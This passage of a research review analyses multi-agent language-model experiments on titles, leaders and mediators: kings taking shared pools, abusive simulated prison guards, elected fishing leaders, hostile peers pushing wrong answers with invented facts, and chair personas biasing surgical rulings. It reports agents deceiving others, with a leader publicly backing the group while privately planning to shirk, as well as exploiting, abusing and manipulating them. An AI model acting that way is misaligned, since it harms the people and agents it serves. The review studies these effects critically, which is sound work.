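Agents evidently did not need the title to dominate others. GPT-4o-mini's last mover still took nearly everything at once without the word "king" in its role. GPT-4o's last mover was neither greedier nor more generous without the title. Borah concludes that the behaviour comes from the structure of the game rather than the literary associations of the labels.

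This conclusion is convincing for GPT-4o-mini, because its king's reasoning was a payoff calculation that would be the same whatever the role was called. But the general conclusion rests on only five runs of one game for each of two models. Borah also set the models' randomness to zero, so each model's five runs partly repeated one another. Even five independent successes would be compatible with a true survival rate as low as 55%.

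A small effect from the title is also unlikely to show in these two models, because one ends every game immediately and the other never does. It would be more likely to show in o3, which survived two of its five king games, or DeepSeek-V3.2, which survived three. About 60 runs per version would usually be enough to detect a change in the survival rate from 50% to 75%.

o3 and GPT-5 would be worth testing for another reason. Their peasants grabbed what they could because of what they expected the dominant agent to do, and "the king will take it all" may be an easier thought than "Agent D will take it all". Neither of the models in the control had this problem, so the control says little about whether a title frightens subordinates.

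The king's prompt also contains the phrase "sovereign right". If the neutral version kept the phrase, it still hinted that Agent D was a monarch. If Borah removed it, the two prompts differed in slightly more than their labels. Either way, a rerun should describe the power in plain terms, such as "you may take any amount that remains".

### The missing combination

Title and power can each be present or absent, which gives four combinations. SovSim covers three of them.

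| | Moves last and can take everything | Same rights as everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| **Called "king"** | The king game | Not tested |
| **Neutral name** | The control with Agent D | The citizens game, more or less |

The comparison is approximate, because "citizen" is itself a mild label and the citizens game doesn't single out one agent as a future king.

Borah's control compares the two cells on the left to estimate how much a title adds when an agent already has power. For these two models, it adds roughly nothing. The effect of a title on an agent without power is the difference between the two cells on the right, and the cells on the left can't be used to estimate it.

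A title may have a different effect when its holder also has power. An agent that can take the whole pool already has a strong incentive to do so under the payoff formula, so a title has little to add. If all four agents have the same rights, the payoff formula gives them the same incentives, and only a title could set one apart. An agent that is king in name only might then take a little more. The peasants might also leave it more than its share, which would be deference in the strict sense because the king couldn't punish or override them.

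Choi and colleagues' conversations come close to the missing condition, in which agents have different titles but equal power, though in a different setting. If the titles, and not merely a difference in prompts, made their GPT-4o agents less inclined to agree, then a title can matter even when power is equal. But the results may not carry over to SovSim, where agents have something to lose, because an agent loses nothing by holding an opinion.

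Testing the title without the power would take only a small change to the software. The citizens' prompt already includes the statement "No citizen has any special privileges". An experimenter could call one agent the king and the rest peasants, and have all four choose at the same time. The prompt would need to keep an equivalent statement, because a model might otherwise assume that the king has powers the prompt doesn't mention. The amounts that the king and the peasants take would be a better measure than survival, since almost every citizens game lasts to the end. Amounts taken before the final round would be especially useful, because many agents take as much as they can in the final round.

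The boss game has a similar gap. Borah's figures cover only a boss with a $30 limit and a king with no limit, so they don't separate the effect of the title from that of the power. A king with a $30 limit could be compared with the boss to measure the effect of the grander title, and with the unlimited king to measure the effect of the power.

### Guards and prisoners

Domination can also mean abuse, and the best-known experiment on abuse between agents changes nearly everything at once. *I Want to Break Free!* (Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues, 2025) had one agent play a prison guard and another a prisoner. The set-up was modelled on the Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971, in which students played guards and prisoners until the guards' abuse ended the study early.

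The guard's goal was always to maintain order and control. The prisoner's was either to get an extra hour in the yard or to escape. Some prompts also gave both agents a personality, making the guard abusive or respectful and the prisoner rebellious or peaceful, while others left both personalities blank. The guard sent ten messages and the prisoner nine, with the guard starting and ending each conversation.

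The study covers 2,400 conversations on six models. Campedelli and colleagues analysed 1,600 of them because some models could not keep to their roles, and the prisoner would start speaking as the guard or the guard as the prisoner. The detailed figures below are from the first version of *I Want to Break Free!* (Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues, 2024), which used five models and kept 993 conversations on three of them: Llama 3, Command-r and Orca 2.

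An automatic classifier judged whether each message was toxic. The researchers then estimated how the personalities changed the share of toxic messages. Adding up their estimates gives the following differences from conversations in which neither agent had a personality:

| Guard | Prisoner | Change in toxic messages |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive | Rebellious | +36 percentage points |
| Abusive | Peaceful | +28 |
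| Respectful | Rebellious | −2 |
| Respectful | Peaceful | −10 |

Replacing an abusive guard with a respectful one lowers the share by 38 points with either prisoner, while the prisoner's personality changes it by only 8 points. Both guards have the same title and power over the prisoner, so the 38-point drop is due to the guard's persona alone.

Campedelli and colleagues also report separate effects for each agent. By their estimates, an abusive guard adds 25 points, a respectful one removes 12, and even a peaceful prisoner adds nearly 3. They read the last figure as a sign that submissiveness may encourage abuse. But a blank guard only ever met a blank prisoner, so there is no way to tell how much of the change from the blank conversations is due to each agent. This problem doesn't affect the totals in the table.

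The guard's persona also affected whether the prisoner succeeded. Among prisoners who tried to persuade the guard, the odds of success were two to three times as high with a respectful guard as in the blank conversations, and less than a quarter as high with an abusive one. The prisoner's goal mattered even more. On Llama 3, prisoners won an extra hour outside in 65% of conversations but escaped in only 3%. Yet guards were about equally hostile whichever goal the prisoner had, so their hostility was not a response to how much the prisoner threatened their control.

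Campedelli and colleagues found hostile conduct even when neither agent had a personality, and they conclude that assigning the roles is enough to produce it. But the prompts without personalities still placed the agents in a prison and instructed the guard to maintain control. Some also included a warning that the conversation might turn abusive or mentioned the Stanford experiment, although the researchers found that these additions made little difference. The result shows that a model doesn't need an instruction to be abusive, but it doesn't show whether the guard's hostility came from the role, the prison setting or the instruction to maintain control.

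The agents seem to have started out hostile rather than become hostile as they talked. Their toxicity usually stayed level or peaked early and then declined. In only a minority of scenarios did it rise over time, as it would if agents grew more abusive as they discovered their power. One agent's toxicity also rarely predicted that of the other's next message, although nine or ten messages per agent are too few to rule out a weak link.

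Even the newest model in the final version, GPT-4.1, dates from April 2025, and today's models may refuse the role or play it more mildly. The setting is also among the most famous in psychology, so an agent playing a guard could be reproducing a story from its training data.

A neutral version of the prison simulation would keep the same goals but remove the prison, and "Agent A" would decide whether "Agent B" gets an hour outside. A second version would keep the "guard" title but have a third party decide the request. The results might differ from those of Borah's control, because taking money in SovSim follows from a payoff formula that is the same for a king and for Agent D. Nothing in the prison simulation rewards an insult, so a guard that insults a prisoner has little basis for doing so except its idea of how guards talk.

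## Does naming or electing a leader help the group?

Borah's kings and the simulated prison guards had power over other agents, and many misused it. Most developers, though, want a leader to help the group finish its task. They can name one in the prompt, let the agents elect one, or build the leader's work into the coordinating software. Each method has helped some groups, but the benefits seem to come more from plans, quotas and well-timed reviews than from the title of leader.

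### Housework with a leader

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of appointing a leader in *Embodied LLM Agents Learn to Cooperate in Organized Teams*. Teams of agents searched the rooms and cupboards of a simulated home for items to prepare afternoon tea. The researchers appointed a leader by adding one sentence to every agent's prompt, such as "Agent 1 is the leader to coordinate the task." The table shows the average number of steps each team needed, so lower is better.

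| Team | No leader | GPT-4 leads | The other model leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4 | 57.8 | 54.7 | – |
| Three GPT-3.5 | 103.0 | – | 92.9 |
| One GPT-4, two GPT-3.5 | 81.1 | 73.3 | 75.7 |
| Two GPT-4, three GPT-3.5 | 42.7 | 39.7 | 48.5 |
| One GPT-4, two Llama 2 70B | 77.0 | 83.7 | 76.0 |

With a leader, the GPT-4 team took about 5% fewer steps and the GPT-3.5 team about 10% fewer. Only the GPT-3.5 result was statistically significant, and only on a one-sided test, which checks only for improvement. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about .10. GPT-4 was a better leader than GPT-3.5 but a worse one than Llama 2, though these differences are no larger than the usual variation between runs.

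Appointing a leader changed how agents talked. In a leaderless mixed team, about half of all messages assigned tasks, corrected someone or asked for help. When one agent was made leader, that share rose above 60% for the leader and fell for the others. But the prompt sentence that appointed the leader also included an instruction to coordinate, so the title may not have caused the change.

In another version, three GPT-4 agents elected a new leader about every ten steps. They finished in 49.2 steps, compared with 54.7 under an appointed leader, but their messages used 135 tokens (words or parts of words) per step instead of 55. The election prompt also told agents to follow the winner, while the appointment prompt had no such instruction. The gain could therefore come from the vote, the extra communication, the change of leaders or the instruction to follow the winner. When the prompt instead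 let agents correct an appointed leader, the team finished almost as quickly, in 50.7 steps, and used far fewer tokens, at 63 per step.

The agents nominated others for leader about five times as often as themselves, sometimes for invented reasons. One agent backed a colleague for being the first to propose a search strategy, although the colleague had proposed none.

Agents seldom settle on a leader when nobody asks them to. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) covers 707 runs in which agents using Qwen3.8-27B shared a forum and had no assigned roles. In 149 runs, agents gave at least eight instructions to named teammates, but one agent gave most of the instructions in only five of those runs. In one of the five, an agent directed its four teammates for five hours as they searched for the source of groundwater contamination. It divided the work, set rules and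 settled disputes, which makes this a clearer case of emergent hierarchy than any in the role-free experiments described earlier. Having a leader brought no obvious advantage, since the team came fourth out of ten teams of its size. The team's best score rose from 60 to 68 while the agent led, and then to 73 after the agent's last post.

### Who knows about the leader

Guo and colleagues told the whole team who the leader was, so the leader and the followers could both react. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025) varied which agents knew who the leader was. Their five agents, all running on Gemini 1.5 Flash, live in a settlement on Mars. The settlement's health starts at 100 and falls by 25 each round, and random events can lower it further. Each agent has ten coins per round to spend on the settlement's health or on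 projects that earn it points. If the settlement's health reaches zero within nine rounds, everyone loses. Otherwise, the agent with the most points wins.

Each prompt also gave the agent a social value orientation, an angle for how much it cares about others' results compared with its own. The angles were −15° (competitive), 0° and 15° (individualistic), 30° (prosocial) and 60° (altruistic). The same five characters played in every game, and the researchers varied only which one led and who knew who the leader was. The survival rates below are averages over the five possible leaders, calculated from Slumbers and colleagues' totals.

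| Condition | Does the leader know? | Do the others know? | Games survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leader | – | – | 81% |
| Only the leader knows | Yes | Only if the leader tells them | 67% |
| Everyone knows | Yes | Yes | 83% |
| Everyone except the leader knows | No | Yes | 67% |

The last condition isolates how followers react to the label. The leader is not told that it leads, so it has no reason to behave differently from an ordinary player. If the group does better or worse than a leaderless one, the cause should be the followers' response.

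Slumbers and colleagues conclude that a leader whom everyone recognises improves survival. Groups with an announced leader did do better than groups in the other two leader conditions, but only two points better than groups with no leader. The other two conditions did 14 points worse than having no leader. Followers in those groups may have waited for direction from a leader that had not been told to give any.

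The separation is also less complete than it looks. Each agent decides separately how to spend its coins, but a single call to the model writes each planning meeting, with lines for all five players. If that call identifies the leader, the model may make that player speak like a leader, even when the player is not supposed to know about the role.

In all three conditions, survival fell as the leader became more concerned for others, and was lowest when the 30° or 60° agent led. Slumbers and colleagues suggest that selfish leaders persuade others to pay. In one game, the competitive leader told the meeting that "the Port's health comes first" and then privately planned to spend as little on it as possible. In the leaderless games, the altruist already gave about seven coins per round and the competitive agent about three, so an altruistic leader had little more to give. This explanation requires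 followers to give more under a selfish leader, which is an inference because Slumbers and colleagues report who survived and who won, but not what followers paid under each leader.

### Elections at a shared lake

Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, studied 8 or 20 agents who fish in one lake for up to six months. The lake holds 100 tons of fish. After each month's catch, the remaining stock multiplies by a random factor between 1 and 3, up to the 100-ton limit. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the game ends. With elections, each month runs as follows:

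1. Four candidates, each with its own social value orientation, write agendas that include fishing quotas.
2. The other agents vote, and the candidate with the most votes wins.
3. Every agent reads the winning agenda and privately decides how much to catch. Nothing forces it to respect the quota.
4. The leader alone sees what each agent caught. It writes a report, which may be false, and opens a discussion.

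Some groups had one fixed leader instead of an election. Leaderless groups had only neutral agents, and no agent wrote an agenda or a report. The researchers used GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and in half of the games the prompt allowed agents to deceive one another. The table averages their published results for eight combinations of model, group size and honesty prompt.

| Leader | Months survived (of 6) | Total catch in tons |
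|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 120 |
| Elected | 4.7 | 172 |
| Fixed, prosocial | 5.5 | 188 |
| Fixed, altruistic | 5.3 | 170 |
| Fixed, individualistic | 2.6 | 141 |
| Fixed, competitive | 1.1 | 101 |

Faulkner and colleagues report that elected leadership raised social welfare (the total catch) by 55.4% and survival time by 128.6%. The averages in the table imply smaller but still large gains of about 43% and 58%.

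Groups with a fixed prosocial leader did better than groups with elections, so voting may be useful mainly as protection from a bad leader. Voters favoured prosocial and altruistic candidates, and competitive ones often received no votes. The choice was easy because selfish candidates could be open about their aims, as when one individualistic candidate promised in its agenda to "create divisions among the other fishermen". Choosing well would be harder if such candidates hid their aims.

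Followers caught less when they had a prosocial leader. With GPT-4o and honest prompts, groups of eight without a leader caught about 62 tons per month, or nearly 8 tons per agent. With a fixed prosocial leader, the group caught about 38 tons and the leader took 5 of them, so the followers must have averaged about 5 tons each.

The title, the agenda and the extra communication were all introduced together, so we can't tell which of them caused this. The timing suggests it was the agenda, because agents receive it before the first catch and have their first discussion afterwards. Leaderless groups of 20 GPT-4.1 agents emptied the lake in the first month of every run, before they could talk. Gemini's leaderless groups fished too little. They survived in 80 to 90% of runs, but with honest prompts they caught only about 19 tons per month. Elections hardly changed how long these groups lasted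 but raised their total catch from 114 to 213 tons. A quota can correct both overfishing and underfishing because it gives every agent the same target.

Elections also changed who was in the group. In a group of eight, half of the agents were candidates with their own personalities, and the losing candidates kept fishing. Some of the gain may come from having more considerate agents at the lake, regardless of who leads. A better control would keep the same eight agents and post a prosocial agenda on a noticeboard, with no leader and no vote.

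Faulkner and colleagues measured influence by counting how often agents mentioned one another or named each other as the next speaker. Prosocial candidates scored 82.6 and competitive ones 63.4, but the difference was not statistically significant. In groups with more selfish candidates, individualists scored highest on a version that gives more weight to mentions by prominent agents. The researchers call these candidates influential outsiders. But agents also mention agents they criticise, and a mention doesn't show that anyone changed their catch. The fall in followers' catches is better evidence of influence than these scores.

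### Leadership without a leader

In Kwak (2026), in *Leadership as Coordination Control*, no agent has the title. Three agents answer a question independently, and then a controller, which is part of the coordinating software, decides what they should do next. Kwak based three controllers on theories of human leadership:

- **Transactional:** accept answers that meet a standard, send the others back for revision, and stop once two of the three agents agree.
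- **Transformational:** announce a shared goal and give each agent a different line of reasoning to explore.
- **Situational:** reopen the discussion when the agents disagree or their reasons conflict, and otherwise bring it to a close.

Kwak compared these controllers with undirected discussion and with a simple majority vote on the first answers. Every method started from the same first answers, so any difference came from what happened next. The questions covered common sense, likely explanations of events, social norms and a mixture of the three. Kwak tested each controller with three open-weight models, which gave 36 comparisons with the vote.

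The controllers produced a significant gain in only two of the 36. Both were with Llama 4 Scout on questions about social norms, where its initial majority was right only 42.7% of the time. The table shows its results on those questions and on hard mathematics, which Kwak tested separately.

| Method | Keeps the initial majority (norms) | Repairs a wrong majority (norms) | Accuracy (norms) | Accuracy (maths) |
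|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undirected discussion | 92.3% | 4.1% | 43.3% | 73.6% |
| Transactional | 98.0% | 0.6% | 43.0% | 72.0% |
| Transformational | 87.7% | 14.0% | 48.3% | 66.4% |
| Situational | 72.7% | 28.5% | 51.3% | 68.0% |

The transactional controller locked the team into its first majority, right or wrong. In effect it was an expensive way to count votes. The situational controller escaped wrong majorities more often, but reopening a settled question can also ruin a correct answer. Kwak separates the two effects:

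gain over the vote = P(majority wrong) × repair rate − P(majority right) × damage rate

Across the main tests, the situational controller repaired 14.0% of wrong majorities and damaged 4.1% of correct ones. If the initial majority is wrong on 40% of questions, accuracy rises by about 3 percentage points. If it is wrong on 10%, accuracy falls by about 2 points. Gains and losses cancel out when the majority is wrong on about 23% of questions.

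A high error rate does not guarantee that a leader will help, because plain discussion may correct the mistakes, or neither approach may work. In mathematics, Llama's initial majority was wrong 40% of the time, yet undirected discussion was the most accurate method for all three models. Kwak suggests that agents can usually spot a wrong numerical answer when they check it. On contested moral dilemmas, where the "correct" answer was whatever most members of an online community said, neither discussion nor control helped.

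The timing of an intervention mattered more than having someone intervene. In one comparison, a controller that chose actions at random corrected 0.9% of wrong majorities, while the situational controller corrected 13.3%. Kwak also tried a language model that coordinated the team through free-form messages, which is closer to the usual "leader" agent. With Gemma 4 31B as the model, the team's answers were 6 to 8 points less accurate than the simple vote on all four question sets.

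### When a leader helps

A leader seems most useful when agents need a common plan before they act and have no easy way to agree on one, as with the first month's catch at the lake. When agents are looking for a correct answer and can discuss it, a developer should start with a vote or plain discussion. A controller is worth adding only if the first majority is often wrong, the agents can find the right answer, and discussion alone doesn't get them there. Kwak found all three conditions together in just one combination of model and task, so this rule is promising but not yet established.

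Selfish leaders did best on Mars and worst at the lake, possibly because of how the payoffs work. When the settlement on Mars collapses, everyone loses their points, so even a selfish leader needs the others to keep the settlement going. At the lake, agents keep what they have already caught. Fixed competitive leaders there took an average of 23 to 65 tons per month, depending on the model and setting, and most of these games ended in the first month.

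This damage came partly from the leader's own fishing, which would have hurt the group even if another agent had led. But the leader's position seems to matter too. Some elections included one candidate of each type, so a competitive agent was present but rarely led. These groups lasted 4.7 months on average, compared with 1.1 under a fixed competitive leader. With GPT-4o and honest prompts, the competitive agent caught about 11 tons per month instead of 35. The more considerate candidates may also have helped, but the competitive agent did much less harm when another agent set the quota. A leader's disposition probably matters most when the leader can profit from the group's failure.

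## Can mediators and chairs be captured?

A leader can openly push its own plan, but a mediator should favour no party and a chair should rule on the evidence it has heard. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that a few lines in a chair's prompt, or enough agents arguing for one side, can greatly change the outcome. None of the experiments described here tests whether a mediator favours the party with the higher title, which is the kind of capture that role labels would cause.

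### How to test for capture

Capture is a tilt that the merits don't explain, so a mediator that usually sides with the director may not be captured. The director may usually have the better case. To tell the difference, an experimenter can swap the titles and leave the arguments alone:

1. Record one statement from each of two parties, A and B, who disagree.
2. Show the mediator both statements, calling A the director and B the trainee, and record its ruling.
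3. Swap the titles without changing a word of the statements, and record the ruling again.
4. Repeat this for many disputes, varying which statement comes first, because models can favour an answer for its position.

The tilt is then a simple difference:

tilt = A's share of rulings as director − A's share as trainee

Suppose A wins 70% of rulings as director and 50% as trainee. The director title then raises A's win rate by 20 percentage points. A also wins 60% on average across the two roles, but that may only mean that A has the better case.

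To test whether a title sways a mediator, the experimenter must choose a dispute on which the title has no bearing. "Doctor" is evidence about who is right when a doctor and a patient disagree about a dose, but not when they disagree about who booked a meeting room. In a live conversation, a mediator that treats the parties differently will get different answers from them, so the experimenter should measure either the mediator's first message or its ruling on a finished transcript.

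The same method works for other sources of tilt.

| Possible source | What to change | What to keep fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | Which party has the higher title | Both arguments |
| Numbers | How many agents repeat one side's argument | The content of the argument |
| Eloquence | The length and style of one side's argument | The facts in it |
| The mediator's own prompt | Its persona, rules or employer | Everything the parties say |

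A slanted prompt can bias a mediator before any party has spoken. In So and Imas's experiment, for instance, advisers leaned towards a bonus more strongly when it belonged to their own supervisor.

### Mediators that talk and mediators that act

Most language-model mediators ask questions, sum up and suggest compromises. In game theory, a mediator instead acts on behalf of any agent that agrees to it. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) uses this definition, which comes from the game theorists Monderer and Tennenholtz. Each agent first decides whether to commit, which means handing over its move. The mediator then moves for every agent that committed.

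Their example is a prisoner's dilemma. Two agents get 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect, while an agent that defects against a cooperator gets 7 and leaves its partner with −5. The mediator cooperates if both agents committed, and otherwise defects for the one that did. Each agent then faces these payoffs:

| Its own choice | The other defects | The other cooperates | The other commits |
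|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Cooperate | −5 | 2 | −5 |
| Commit | 0 | 7 | 2 |

Committing never gives an agent a lower payoff than defecting, and it gives a higher one when the other agent also commits. Two selfish agents can therefore both commit and end up cooperating.

This mediator responds only to who committed, so neither a title nor a clever speech can change what it does. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave language models such a mediator and told them its full plan in advance. Without any added mechanism, all six models consistently defected in one-shot dilemmas. Mediation and binding contracts were the most effective at getting capable models to cooperate, ahead of repeated play and reputation systems.

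The rule still has to be written by someone, and it can favour one party. The safeguard is that agents can refuse to commit. When Ivanov and colleagues trained mediators only to maximise the group's total payoff, agents sometimes refused, so the researchers added constraints that made committing worthwhile for each agent. People in a discussion can't opt out in the same way. They can reject a proposed compromise, but they still hear the mediator's summary of the argument.

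### Hostile majorities and persuasive peers

*Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) studies a representative agent that weighs the competing views of five peers and then gives the final answer. The agent isn't mediating between parties, but its mistakes are easy to count because the questions have right answers.

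In each trial, the researchers told some peers to argue for a particular wrong answer, using invented facts if necessary. The rest answered normally. Each peer gave an answer and usually a one-sentence reason. The representative saw these in random order, under labels such as "agent 1".

The table shows its accuracy on questions about race and ethnicity from BBQ, a test of social bias. The clear questions include the answer in their text, while the right answer to the unclear ones is that nobody can tell. The hostile peers always ran on GPT-4o.

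| Hostile peers | GPT-4o, clear | GPT-4o, unclear | o4-mini, clear | o4-mini, unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 1 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 2 | 98% | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 3 | 79% | 88% | 88% | 67% |
| 4 | 60% | 47% | 83% | 55% |
| 5 | 52% | 24% | 72% | 28% |

Two hostile peers did almost no harm, but three did a lot. Reasoning before answering, as o4-mini does, helped with the clear questions but not reliably with the unclear ones. On harder questions, from science and engineering, GPT-4o's accuracy also fell, from 54% with no hostile peers to 20% with five.

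Ko and colleagues compare this to people who conform under social pressure. A simpler explanation is that the representative followed its instructions, which were to choose an answer "based on the responses generated by other agents", with no warning that some of them might lie. Following the majority of five honest, independent peers would usually be sensible.

The hostile peers were not independent, though, because they all ran on the same model and had near-identical instructions that named the same wrong answer. The representative's real mistake was to count their answers as independent evidence. A party to a dispute could exploit this mistake by sending five agents where its opponent sends one, so a mediator should compare the agents' reasons and ignore how many agents repeat them.

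The researchers also varied how capable the hostile peers were. Against three of them, a representative running on Qwen2.5 7B got 30% of questions right on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult academic questions, when the peers ran on the same model and 23% when they ran on the larger Qwen2.5 14B. A representative running on the 14B model got 31% right when the hostile peers also ran on 14B and 37% when they ran on 7B.

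Ko and colleagues call this perceived expertise, but the representative could only react to what its peers wrote, because it saw no titles or model names. Larger models presumably write more convincing arguments for wrong answers, so the result is evidence about the effect of eloquence and doesn't test the effect of rank.

The two Qwen representatives did worse against three hostile peers running Qwen2.5 14B than against three running GPT-4o in five of eight comparisons, although GPT-4o is generally the more capable model. They did better in two and equally well in one. Ko and colleagues suggest that a model is more easily persuaded by arguments from its own model family. Eight comparisons can't establish this, but if it is true, a mediator could favour whichever party runs on a similar model.

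Longer arguments mattered less than the paper's summary implies. When a single hostile peer expanded its reason from one sentence to three paragraphs, a Qwen2.5 14B representative's score fell by about 10 points on clear BBQ questions but barely changed on unclear ones. On MMLU-Pro, neither Qwen model's score fell by more than 3 points. Three paragraphs can hold more arguments than one sentence, so the 10-point drop may not come from length alone.

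The peers' rhetoric also had mixed effects. Three hostile peers appealed to their own credibility, to logic or to emotion. None of these styles did extra damage to the 7B representative. The 14B model lost up to 7 points on unclear BBQ questions, and appeals to credibility and logic also hurt it on MMLU-Pro. The credibility style comes closest to testing rank, because its prompt told peers to stress their experience and authority. But the peers' arguments changed along with these claims, so the effect of claimed authority can't be separated from the effect of the arguments. The result fits Yao and colleagues' concern that judges may echo the more polished debater.

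### Chairs with different temperaments

A chair's own prompt can matter even more than what the others say. Bai and colleagues built a simulated surgical department in October 2026 and gave its chair the final decision. Seven agents discussed 20 published cases of degenerative cervical myelopathy, in which wear in the neck compresses the spinal cord. Each discussion had three stages:

1. Five agents report. A resident and a radiologist present the case, and a neurologist, an anaesthetist and a rehabilitation physician assess the risks and the alternatives to surgery.
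2. The chair's deputy sets out options and objections, and the rehabilitation physician replies, arguing for treatment without surgery.
3. The chair rules. It can operate now, order more tests first, choose treatment without surgery or postpone. It can also ask for a second round of discussion.

The researchers generated the five reports once for each case and replayed them word for word, so differences between chairs can't come from the reports. They gave the chair no persona or made it consultative, autocratic or avoidant. They wrote each persona in two versions, one as rules of conduct and the other as a description of character traits only.

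| Chair | Operates now, rules | Operates now, traits only | Plans surgery now or later, rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 57% | – | 100% |
| Consultative | 52% | 40% | 100% |
| Autocratic | 93% | 78% | 100% |
| Avoidant | 2% | 15% | 88% |

The personas mostly changed when the department would operate, and rarely whether it would operate at all. An avoidant chair nearly always ordered more tests and chose treatment without surgery in only 3% of rulings.

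The autocratic chair had instructions to rule directly and to reject objections from rehabilitation medicine "briskly", and the avoidant chair had instructions to prefer the option without surgery. The figures of 93% and 2% therefore partly reflect models following instructions. They also show how easily a developer can write capture into a prompt, since the rehabilitation physician had little chance of persuading a chair instructed to reject its objections.

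The trait descriptions are a better test of temperament because they contained no words about treatment, tests, patients' families or other specialists. The autocratic chair's description, for example, included the line "Your self-esteem is closely bound to being the authority who is right." Even so, the autocratic persona kept 57% of its effect on how often the chair chose to operate immediately, and the avoidant persona kept 76%.

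A chair can bias a decision even when nobody has told it whom to favour. A decisive chair helps whichever party wants to act, and an anxious chair helps whichever wants to wait. Developers who describe a mediator as "decisive" may therefore favour one party without meaning to.

Traits alone did not reproduce all the effects of the rules. Under the rules, the autocratic chair failed to address 72% of the warning signs the neurologist raised. With traits alone, it failed to address 50%, the same as a chair without a persona. The avoidant chair involved the family in 78% of decisions under the rules but in only 8% with traits alone. Bai and colleagues suggest that safety training may stop models from inferring such bad practice from a character sketch, though they didn't test this.

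The deputy's prompt changed along with the chair's. In the rules version, the deputy facing an autocratic chair had instructions to offer one option, keep it short and soften its disagreement, and its objections fell from 3.4 per discussion to 1.0. Because the chair had a different persona and also faced less opposition, the effects can't be attributed to the chair's prompt alone.

The trait version, in which the deputy read only a description of the chair and decided how to respond, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The deputy still raised 3.0 objections with the autocratic chair, yet that chair chose to operate now 21 points more often than a chair without a persona. A quieter deputy is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, and a test that changed only the chair's prompt would settle the question.

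For the two models tested, the choice of persona mattered more than the choice of model. On ten of the cases, Bai and colleagues switched the chair and deputy from DeepSeek V4 Pro to GPT-5.6 Terra. The rate at which chairs chose to operate immediately changed by 3 to 20 percentage points, depending on the persona. With GPT-5.6 Terra, the autocratic persona still raised that rate by 30 points and the avoidant persona lowered it by 50.

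### Why steadier rulings were not more reliable

Some developers of clinical systems run the same case several times and treat agreement between the runs as a sign of reliability. By that standard, the strong personas look like an improvement: all three runs agreed in 85% of cases with an autocratic chair and 90% with an avoidant one, compared with 50% without a persona.

But runs also agree more often when a chair nearly always gives the same ruling. If each run picked its ruling at random, in the proportions that the chair used overall, the chance of three matching rulings would be the sum of the cubed shares:

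chance of full agreement = p₁³ + p₂³ + p₃³ + …

The autocratic chair chose to operate now in 56 of 60 rulings and ordered tests in the other four. At those rates, three rulings would all match by chance (56/60)³ + (4/60)³, or 81%, of the time. They actually matched 85% of the time, only about 4 points more. Without a persona, the chair's rulings matched 50% of the time, 25 points above the 25% expected by chance.

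| Chair, rules version | All three runs agree | Expected by chance | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 50% | 25% | 0.31 |
| Consultative | 40% | 25% | 0.20 |
| Autocratic | 85% | 81% | 0.20 |
| Avoidant | 90% | 86% | 0.31 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for none and 1 for perfect agreement. No persona raised kappa, but with only 20 cases the estimates are imprecise, and the personas could have had a modest effect in either direction. The rise in raw agreement isn't evidence that they helped, because a chair that ordered surgery for every patient without reading the file would also agree with itself every time.

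This can hide how difficult a case is. One 75-year-old man had a worsening gait and signs of both a compressed spinal cord and normal pressure hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain. The chair without a persona reached three different conclusions in three runs. The autocratic chair ordered neck surgery every time and never mentioned the hydrocephalus. In the published case, surgeons operated on the neck, but the man's gait kept deteriorating and he later needed a shunt to drain the fluid. His outcome doesn't prove that the first operation was wrong, but conflicting conclusions across runs would at least have alerted someone to the difficulty.

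The autocratic chair still responded somewhat to the evidence. Its decisions varied only for the three patients for whom the chair without a persona never chose immediate surgery. The persona seems to have lowered the chair's threshold for operating but roughly preserved its ranking of the cases.

### When the mediator steers the parties

A mediator can also influence the people or agents it is supposed to serve. In *MAEBE* (Erisken, Gothard and colleagues, 2025), six agents running on different models rated moral statements from 1 to 7. A supervisor spoke to each agent separately, passed on summaries of the others' answers and tried to get them all to agree on one answer. In another version, the supervisor also had instructions to talk agents out of their first answers.

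Another model classified the one-sentence reasons the agents gave. Peer pressure accounted for 28.5% of reasons with the ordinary supervisor and 43.9% with the supervisor that tried to change the agents' minds. Sycophancy towards the supervisor stayed at 0.3%.

The agents had no shared chat and learned about their peers only from the supervisor, so an agent that gave in to the group was giving in to the supervisor's account of it. A mediator with an agenda could therefore present its own preference as the consensus, and the agents' stated reasons would not reveal this. However, Erisken and colleagues did not check whether the supervisor's summaries were accurate, and the agents' prompt also invited them to consider one another's answers. The experiment tested how the agents responded to pressure, not whether the supervisor could be captured.

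AI facilitators can also steer people without being told to. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked groups of three people to divide a donation budget between three charities after a five-minute online discussion. The donations were real and totalled $7,200. In the larger of their two studies, 225 groups each talked once without a facilitator, once with a Gemini model that summarised the discussion and once with a Gemini model that looked for common failures, such as agreeing without giving reasons.

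Neither facilitator significantly increased agreement. But the share given to one charity, the Global Fund for Women, was 3.8 points lower with the summarising facilitator and 5.5 points lower with the other. Parisi and colleagues suggest that facilitators repeated the splits people had proposed and so gave unusual proposals more weight. The summarising facilitator had the opportunity to do this, since it wrote an average of 186 words per discussion, compared with 128 from the three participants combined.

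The result is exploratory, and its reported significance (p < .001) may be overstated. The test assumes independent observations, but people who have just talked to one another tend to give similar answers. It is also unclear whether this was capture. The participants had random animal names and no ranks, and the analysis doesn't show that the facilitators favoured any particular person. A first step towards testing for capture would be to count whose proposals the facilitator repeats.

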